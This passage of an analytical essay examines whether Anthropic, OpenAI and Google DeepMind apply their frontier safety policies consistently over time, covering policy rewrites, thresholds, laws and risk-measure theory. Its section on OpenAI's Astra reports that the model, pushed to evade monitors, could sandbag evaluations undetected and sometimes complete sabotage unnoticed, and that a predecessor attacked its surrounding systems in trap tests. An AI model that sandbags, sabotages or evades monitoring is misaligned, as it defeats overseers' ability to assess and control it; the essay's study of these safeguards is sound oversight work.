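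Critics on the forums where Karnofsky's defence appeared said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding. Some said people had chosen jobs on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open admission to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports.

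Anthropic's own words support the critics' reading of the original promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it was adopting its policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had required safeguards "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, although the footnote in version 2.2 had made an exception for cases where they did not. Anthropic can reasonably say it was free to withdraw the promise, because the first version included a procedure for changing the policy. But that version also led readers to expect that most updates would be incremental, such as a new level or a slightly modified test, and a comprehensive rewrite that removes the pause commitment is a much larger change.

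Whether Anthropic was time-inconsistent depends on what it expected while the old policy was in force. Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and during that year Anthropic issued two versions of the policy that kept the commitment to pause. He was one employee making a proposal, and he describes a long and effortful process, so the outcome may have been open for most of that time. But he writes that he doesn't believe any leading developer will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If Anthropic's leaders already thought so in 2025, they were publishing a standard they did not expect to apply.

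Some outsiders, including one critic of Karnofsky's post, say they had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader replied that such claims are credible only with links to the original predictions.

### What links one judgement to the next in version 3.4

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier models it uses internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving its safeguards. The clauses that connect one judgement to another mostly require Anthropic to look back at earlier judgements and explain its reasoning.

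| Clause in version 3.4 | What it fixes over time | Closest form of consistency | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons stay at least as robust | A floor under existing protection | Weak acceptance, since it rules out a planned loosening | Who decides whether a changed safeguard is as robust |
| Practices match the last Risk Report, or Anthropic reports the deviation | A description to compare later conduct with | None | How much risk a deviation may add, beyond a "strong attempt" to avoid a significant lasting increase |
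| Each report reviews internal deployments since the last one that no report has covered | Which decisions get a second look | A check for drift after the event | What happens if a decision now looks wrong |
| Anthropic strives not to lower its Roadmap goals simply because it can't achieve them | The direction of some revisions | Weak acceptance, applied to goals instead of releases | Every other reason for lowering a goal |
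| Anthropic delays models as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards | A stricter standard for two possible futures | A limit that depends on news | What it does if a strong competitor has weak safeguards |

Mowshowitz considers the situation missing from the last row the most likely of all, and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead.

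A duty to explain can still restrain people. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to a proposed change because the company would have to justify it in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that would increase risk but doesn't rule any of them out. This is one insider's account, but the effect is plausible, and the duty to report deviations extends it to everything in a Risk Report.

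In its review of internal deployments, Anthropic asks whether earlier decisions still appear reasonable given what it has learnt since. A decision can look bad in hindsight without having been inconsistent, because nobody can use evidence that doesn't exist yet. But if Anthropic repeatedly finds that earlier decisions were riskier than they seemed, its estimates are changing in a foreseeable direction. Readers could notice this only if each report included the original estimate next to the new one.

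The clause on missed goals addresses a real weakness, because goals don't constrain a company if everyone expects it to lower them after a miss. But the clause is hard to apply. In 2024 Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days and then doubled the testing interval, citing the quality of the tests. The current clause covers only Roadmap goals, but even if it had applied then, Anthropic could have argued that it was not changing the rule "simply because" it had missed the deadline. Most developers in that position could find a similar reason.

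Anthropic's policy keeps one baseline fixed. To decide whether a model can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon, the company compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless because it was only slightly more useful than the last. If ten successive models each raised the chance of an attack by one percentage point, comparing each model with its predecessor would show an increase of only one point every time, even though the total increase over the 2023 baseline would be ten points.

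Other definitions also changed within months. In version 3.0, from February, Anthropic counted the threshold for automated AI research as met if a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.4, from July, the doubling is relative to the pace the company would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Constant or slowing overall progress would not meet this test, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. A model might therefore have met the February definition but not the July one. Anthropic says that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has proven difficult to define.

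The threshold for novel weapons in version 3.4 requires more ability but less harm than the one in version 3.0, so neither is stricter in both respects. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help, for instance, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under version 3.4, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. To find out whether the revision changed a verdict, Anthropic would have to judge the same model under both wordings, which version 3.4 does not require.

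### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023, had a simpler rule. The company would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. This rule works like the fixed limit in the worked model, as long as OpenAI rates every model in the same way.

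The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework keeps only the High and Critical levels, and applies them to what a model can do instead of the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category. The older framework set a maximum for the remaining risk on a published scale, while under the newer one OpenAI judges whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. An outsider can't easily tell whether "sufficiently" meant the same thing in two decisions.

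In 2025 OpenAI also added a clause about rivals. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

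These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which required only that a rival be about to cross a threshold. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival sets a very low minimum if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk has the same gap as a limit on each separate release, unless OpenAI measures every adjustment from a single starting point.

Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company still used the Critical level when it judged Astra in early September. A rewrite could keep both levels and still greatly change what OpenAI may release once a model has reached one of them, because that depends on the standard for safeguards and the clause about rivals.

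Google DeepMind issued versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. In the first, Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further tuning, much like Anthropic's original schedule. In the second, it recommended some safeguards for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google therefore tied its commitments to rivals' actions a year before Anthropic did in version 3.0, but did not attach conditions like OpenAI's. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

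### Whether the law requires consistency or explanation

Williams and Freund point out that company policies shaped the first laws on frontier AI. The laws share the policies' emphasis on explanation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

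The law sets no test for an adequate justification and does not forbid a developer from loosening its framework. A developer could refuse a release in June, relax its framework in July and approve the same release a day later. It could do this even if it had planned the whole sequence in May, provided it made no misleading statements. The developer has 30 days to publish its justification, so the public might not read it until after the release.

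The duty to comply has more force because it makes a developer's promises legally binding for as long as they stand. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But a law that penalises developers only for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic calls its Roadmap items goals instead of commitments so that it won't violate SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily change the document that the law covers.

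The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That limit was vague, but a developer could not have revised it by editing its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it less strict and brought it close to California's approach, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

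The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring consistency. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Whenever they update their framework, they record how and why in a changelog.

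The Code also requires less scrutiny, including less outside evaluation, of models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, a new model must not create materially different dangers or score noticeably higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and the developer must know of no other difference that could be expected to raise the risk. This resembles the ranking condition behind time consistency, because an earlier verdict carries over to a later model that is no riskier.

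The rule also limits gradual drift. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, so a developer can't justify ten successive models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, by comparing each only with the one before it. But the category determines only how closely a developer must examine the next model. Between two full assessments, a signatory may still change the level of risk it accepts, as long as it records the reason.

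## What the record of release decisions shows

Three sequences of decisions from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to show how much a reader can learn from a developer's recorded reasons. In each, a verdict or a standard changed, and the cause could have been new information, a new way of measuring the risk, or a new tolerance for it. The last two are easy to confuse because either can change the verdict when the evidence stays the same. A developer has changed its measure if it stops counting a route to harm because it thinks the route unimportant, and has changed its tolerance if it still thinks the route matters but decides to accept the risk.

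### Anthropic narrows its security standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop. These safeguards include security for a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy without the company's filters. Until then, the security standard had explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most skilled of the employees who might be working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy exempted all state-compromised insiders and also other sophisticated insiders.

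Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed those safeguards, though it had not concluded that they were necessary.

On its web page, Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote, and it gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view those employees did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

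Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that Anthropic had lowered its standard at the last minute. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had the kind of access that now excluded them from the standard.

Anthropic's reasons concern how to measure the risk, and they are sensible but limited. The argument about weapons depends on how the risk from theft compares with the risk from jailbreaks, which can change. Suppose jailbreaks account for 90% of the risk and theft by insiders for 10%. If better filters cut the risk from jailbreaks to a tenth, jailbreaks would contribute 9% of the original total and insiders would still contribute 10%, more than half of what remains. The exemption could therefore become a mistake as filters improve, even if it made sense at first.

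Anthropic did not justify the change with new information. None of its stated reasons involves anything that happened after 31 March, when it issued version 2.1 and left the exemption as it was. By mid-May the company almost certainly knew which model the standard would apply to first, and a revised standard deserves least trust when the company revising it knows that.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's tolerance changed, because they don't know whether the security in place on 22 May would also have met the March standard. If it would have, the amendment made no difference to the release. If not, Anthropic either corrected a rule that was too strict or accepted a risk it had previously refused.

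The amendment has had a lasting effect because Anthropic now plans to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are, which makes the narrowed version the minimum. The company still takes insiders into account in its advice to the industry. It recommends that developers of models that automate AI research show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It doesn't present this as a plan of its own.

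### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It also repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

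On a strict reading, these doubts had arguably already triggered the rule in version 2.2 that Anthropic must treat a model as over a threshold unless it can make the case otherwise. But treating the model as over the threshold would have changed little. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one on Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. ASL-3 security was also in place. Applying a threshold's requirements early is a good response when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, because doing so removes most of the incentive to bias the assessment.

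Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a new one, which Anthropic then reworded twice. In April the company explained that doubling the rate of progress meant AI's overall abilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive.

Doubling productivity can fall well short of doubling the rate of progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. If AI doubled only the pace of work on algorithms, the year would bring a factor of 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half years of normal progress. A reader who took the February text to mean productivity might have counted that as crossing the threshold, but it falls short under the April text.

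Anthropic's two accounts of this change don't quite match. On its web page, the company wrote that neither of its main April amendments significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it said much the same but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its underlying intent.

Anthropic attributed the July rewording, which ruled out a constant or slowing overall pace, to issues raised in discussion, not to a test result. Both rewordings resolved an ambiguity by making the threshold harder to meet. This is weak evidence of a motive, because if each rewording were equally likely to make the threshold harder or easier to meet, both would make it harder a quarter of the time.

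METR, an outside evaluator that had examined Mythos 5.2 in September, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

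METR's estimate measures something slightly different from the doubling in Anthropic's definition. It covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole. Anthropic also compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace was 1 in METR's earlier period and is 2 now, and that AI accounts for 0.7 of the increase and extra computing power for 0.3. Without AI the pace would be 1.3, so the actual pace is only about one and a half times as fast. A doubling in METR's estimate could therefore fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

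The February definition might have led to a different answer because its baseline was 2018–2024. If progress in METR's earlier period was already one and a half times as fast as in those years, twice that pace would be three times the February baseline, and Anthropic would have passed the February mark some time before anyone measured METR's doubling.

On 10 November, the day after it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

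The July definition allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. The word "expects" moves the policy towards weak rejection consistency, because a developer that foresees crossing the threshold next quarter must count it as already crossed. But outsiders don't know how confident Anthropic must be before a forecast counts as an expectation, or when it became that confident. Anthropic is unlikely to have formed this expectation overnight, so it probably already held it when it released version 5.2.

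The release did not break the policy for that reason, because meeting the threshold doesn't by itself stop a release under version 3.4. One firm consequence is that if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on a model above the threshold and redacts so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the fuller text and comment publicly. This rule could soon matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

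The pause in general releases at the end of November is harder to classify. Unless one of the policy's two conditions for a delay applied, the company paused voluntarily, as it had said in April it was free to do.

The November verdict was due in good part to new information, since an outside evaluator found a large acceleration in the company's own data. The July rewording can't explain why the answer was yes, because it made the threshold harder to meet on the point at issue, but it could explain why that answer did not come sooner. METR's criticism of the August report also raises the possibility that Anthropic's estimates are biased. One estimate that turns out too low is weak evidence of bias, but if those in the next two reports are also too low, readers should start adjusting the company's estimates upwards.

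### OpenAI's Astra

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The same document has a firmer rule for models that do reach it: OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

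The company was also dealing with a security incident that involved a different unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of that framework dated from 2023.

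More evidence came in over the next two weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

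On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. This is the clearest case in the three sequences of a verdict changing because of new information. OpenAI applied the 2025 definition almost word for word. It replaced the benchmark, but it also ran the older model on the new test, so readers can see that the difference lies in the models. If anything, OpenAI leaned towards caution, because the definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems and the examples in the announcement come from browser software and one operating system.

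It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting development. It stopped some work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The company could reasonably say that these requirements were the standard it had to specify. The 2025 text does not require it to publish the standard or have anyone else approve it.

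OpenAI also announced the designation together with its judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. For the 25 days before that, Astra was a model that might be Critical. As a result, there was no period when the public knew of a Critical model that OpenAI had not yet cleared, which is the period the halting rule was written for. OpenAI did apply its strictest security to Astra from August onwards, so the delay in naming the level may have made little practical difference. But a developer with worse intentions could use the same delay to avoid the rule completely.

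OpenAI judged Astra, the first Critical model, before it had finished writing down how to judge such models. It released Astra on 3 September without first publishing a new framework. More than three weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its recent practices.

This order creates a difficulty whichever way the new standard turns out. If it is stricter than the safeguards OpenAI used when it released Astra, the company resembles the tightening developer in the worked model, which approved a release shortly before adopting a rule that would have forbidden it. If the standard instead describes what OpenAI did for Astra, the two will agree, but only because the company wrote the standard to fit Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from 18 November, suggests the second outcome. It describes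 isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release, much the same measures that OpenAI introduced or strengthened for Astra. Because the rules are being written after the release, Astra's release can't count as a test that the model passed, although much law develops this way and the resulting rules may be better than guesswork in 2025 would have produced.

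The safeguards improved in several respects. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. This doesn't show that the risk fell, because Astra is also more dangerous when misused. If each successful misuse could do ten times as much damage, the risk from jailbreaks would roughly double. OpenAI's classifiers and account checks should also stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

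OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be above zero. No attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and people will run a popular model many millions of times.

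However, on the day of the release, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that it had largely found this under such pressure, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. But the release relied partly on monitoring as a safeguard. For models at the High level or above, the 2025 framework suggests that the case for the safeguards should hold up against any such ability that testers discover. Outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave this finding in the two days between the designation and the release, or in the weeks before.

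### Verdicts without numbers

The three sequences contain five changes that matter for time consistency.

| Change | Best-supported explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exempts more insiders, May 2025 | A new measure, going by its stated reasons, but possibly a new tolerance | Whether its security also met the March standard |
| Anthropic rewords the research threshold, April and July 2026 | A new measure | Verdicts on the same models under each wording |
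| Anthropic meets the research threshold, November 2026 | Largely new information | The forecast behind the statement, and its date |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, September 2026 | New information | Little more is needed, as the definition stayed the same |
| OpenAI judges Astra's safeguards sufficient, September 2026 | Impossible to tell | The remaining risk it accepted for Astra and for earlier models |

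Developers publish many numbers, but few of them measure risk. By August, OpenAI had published three that people could hold it to. Its new monitoring consumed 20% of computing power. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff should pause the work if they can't establish within a further 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Constantin remarked that month that the 20% was the only such number until OpenAI finished its rewrite, which missed the two time limits. All three numbers usefully commit the company to effort and speed, but a reader can't convert them into a probability of catastrophe.

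Other numbers define the loss L or the abilities that could lead to it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a new generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic's limits for automated research are similar. None of the verdicts in the three sequences includes a probability of severe harm, R(L), or a highest acceptable value, c.

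Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its Risk Reports would quantify risk across all its deployed models, but its policy requires only an overall assessment, which need not include numbers. AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it said the new framework was better than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance and so the document was not much of a commitment.

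Without such figures, nobody can check whether a developer's tolerance for risk has risen. Suppose OpenAI had estimated the remaining risk at 0.1% for its last High model and 0.3% for Astra, and had judged both low enough. This would not prove that its tolerance had risen, because it might have accepted 0.3% the first time too. An approval shows only that the tolerance is at least as high as the estimated risk. To find an upper limit, outsiders also need to know which releases the developer refused and the risk it estimated for each. If OpenAI had earlier refused a release at 0.2%, approving Astra at 0.3% would show that its tolerance had risen. Refusals are more informative than approvals, but developers have some reason to keep them quiet.

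Figures would also allow a check for drift between models. Estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2 concern different releases, so a rise from one to the other would not prove drift. But forecasts of whether Anthropic will meet the research threshold by the end of 2026 could be compared from February to November, provided that the company kept the wording of the question the same. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance at 10% in February, 20% in April and 50% in August, then announced in November that it had met the threshold. The squared changes add up to 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.35, while the initial uncertainty was only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster who updates correctly would see that much movement at most about a quarter of the time, so this one series would not be cause for alarm. With a dozen such forecasts on different thresholds, the same test could reveal that a developer regularly recognized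 danger too late.

A developer may object that nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and that a made-up figure would mislead people more than an honest description. This objection is weaker for the chance of crossing a threshold than for the chance of a catastrophe, because the developer itself will announce within months whether the model crossed it. For its automated tests, OpenAI already decides in advance, within the company, what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If it published those scores with a date before testing, outsiders could see whether it later drew the conclusion it had planned. Its safety group could still overrule the score, but would then have to explain why.

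Outside assessors could do some of this work without making the estimates public. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

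The rules on publication may matter more than access for checking consistency. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An assessor can learn what a model did from test logs, but will mostly have to ask employees what the company expected to decide and when it began to expect it.

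## Assumptions that release decisions break

Even if an assessor found out what a developer had expected to decide, and when, a breach of time consistency would count against the developer only if the theory fits its situation. Mathematicians built the theory with banks in mind, and assumed that an assessor can list every possible outcome, judges the same position at each date, can offset a loss with cash, doesn't change the odds by deciding, and receives evidence that nobody has arranged. Release decisions break all five, and the available repairs are only partial.

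### Dangers that nobody had listed

The standard theory assumes that an assessor starts with a complete list of possible outcomes and learns only by ruling some out as evidence arrives. A bank, for example, may not know whether a borrower will default, but it knows that default is possible. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study what happens when the list grows. Columbus could allow for shipwreck or for reaching India, but not for finding a continent he didn't know existed. People also discover links between things they already know. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. An AI safeguard could likewise increase a danger that its designers hadn't linked to it.

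Under Karni and Vierø's rule, when a new outcome is discovered, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a developer puts the chance of serious misuse at 8%, of a serious accident at 2% and of no harm at 90%. It then discovers a new kind of danger and gives it 10%. The old figures shrink to 7.2%, 1.8% and 81%, so misuse is still four times as likely as an accident. An outsider could check that this ratio hasn't changed, because the discovery alone is no reason to worry less about misuse relative to accidents.

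Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't supply the 10%. They show that if the results of different actions are independent, the assessor can work out all the revised probabilities from the chance that each action has the newly discovered result. They doubt that independence always holds. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Similarly, the dangers of a developer's two options, public release and internal use, both depend on what the model can do. A discovery can also rule out something that seemed possible, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the rule to cover this case.

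New dangers also break the principle that a sound estimate doesn't drift in a predictable direction. In the example, the total chance of harm rises from 10% to 19%, and adding a harmful outcome by this rule can never lower it. A developer that keeps finding new dangers will see its estimates rise, and after a few rounds it should expect further increases. It can correct for this by adding "none of the above" to its list. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the idea to many dates. Suppose the known dangers of a model add up to a 2% chance of catastrophe, and one round of testing in four has turned up a new danger that raised such an estimate to 6%. Before the next round, the developer should report ¾ × 2% + ¼ × 6% = 3%.

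But nobody can say how bad an outcome would be if nobody can describe it. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.5, a 1% chance of an unknown harm has a risk of 1.8 if the harm is 10 and 10.8 if it is 20. Vierø's decision-maker treats all unknown consequences as if they were one. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the developer still has to choose a number for how bad that consequence would be.

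Vierø thinks it reasonable to require only forward-looking consistency. Her decision-maker intends to follow the plan but may change course after a discovery, while still maintaining that the plan was right given what the decision-maker was aware of when making it. That seems fair to a developer that finds a new danger in July and refuses a release in September that its February plan would have allowed. It could also excuse too much, because a developer can call almost any change of mind a discovery. An outsider should at least check that the developer's earlier reports didn't mention the danger.

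Genuine discoveries also make estimates more volatile. In Vierø's market model, they have this effect on both prices and price expectations. Augenblick and Rabin's test for excessive movement in beliefs assumes that the possible outcomes are known, so a developer that often finds new dangers could fail it without overreacting to anything.

### A different model each time

The time-consistency equation relates risk assessments of the same loss made at different times. The models a developer considers releasing in February and September are different and carry different losses, so the developer can approve one and refuse the other for any reason without violating the equation.

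One repair is to assess the whole series of releases together. *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows* gives a method for streams of payments. Written for losses, with C_t the loss at date t, the measure has the form

R(C) = the largest value, over all probability models Q and discounting schemes D, of E_Q[Σ D_t C_t] − α(Q, D).

Here D_t, the weight on a loss at date t, starts at 1 and never rises. The penalty α is larger for combinations that the assessor takes less seriously. At each later date, the assessor applies the same kind of measure to the losses still to come. A decision in September is then a step in a plan that the developer judged in February, and the equation applies to it.

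Banks discount later losses because money earns interest in the meantime, a reason that doesn't apply to lives. If the weight on losses fell by 10% with each release, a catastrophe caused by the twentieth release would count for about a seventh as much as the same catastrophe caused by the first, and the developer could lower its measured risk by postponing its riskiest models. If the series of releases is finite, the developer can avoid this by keeping every weight at 1.

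An endless series can pose another problem even if the measure is time consistent. The penalty on a probability model may include what *Risk assessment for uncertain cash flows* calls a "bubble", an amount beyond the sum of the model's later step-by-step penalties. The assessor then gives that model too little weight, and the assessment can stop being safe in the long run. A developer would make a similar mistake if it gave little weight to a pessimistic account of AI risk year after year but could never say which step in the account it found implausible.

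To assess a stream of releases, the developer has to give probabilities for the abilities of models it hasn't built, and say in February what it would do with a September model at each level of ability. Such a plan would be useful even without exact probabilities, since outsiders could compare it with what happened. But a single risk figure for the series doesn't determine how much of the risk belongs to each release. In the worked model, twenty independent releases had a combined risk of about 36, but twenty that shared a hidden flaw had a combined risk of 191. There is no obvious way to divide the extra 155 among them.

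### No reserve against a catastrophe

A bank makes a risky position acceptable by setting R(L) aside in cash. Money could also cover some of the harm from AI, such as the cost of repairing hacked computers. But it can't restore lives, and OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most companies could hold in reserve.

Safeguards are the natural substitute for cash, since developers already decide how much protection a release needs, but one can't give a safeguard a fixed value and subtract it from the risk of any model. Ten pounds in reserve offsets ten pounds of loss, whatever caused it, whereas a filter reduces the chance of only some harms, and its value depends on the model it is applied to. Suppose a filter stops three quarters of catastrophes, each with a harm of 10. With γ = 0.5, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 without the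 filter, adding it lowers the risk from 6.83 to 4.25, a reduction of about 2.6. If the chance is 0.02, the reduction is only about 1.6.

Safeguards are also harder to strengthen than a capital reserve. After bad news, a bank can raise more capital before the loss falls due. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The comparison with a reserve is therefore closest for models that the developer still controls, and for harms that build up slowly enough for it to react.

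A developer can do without the reserve by treating each combination of model and safeguards as a separate loss and deciding which combinations it would accept. The two weak forms of consistency require only these decisions to accept or reject. The ranking condition can still be used too, because it compares losses without adding cash to them. But the developer then has no common unit, so the proof that the ranking condition and the equation are equivalent no longer applies.

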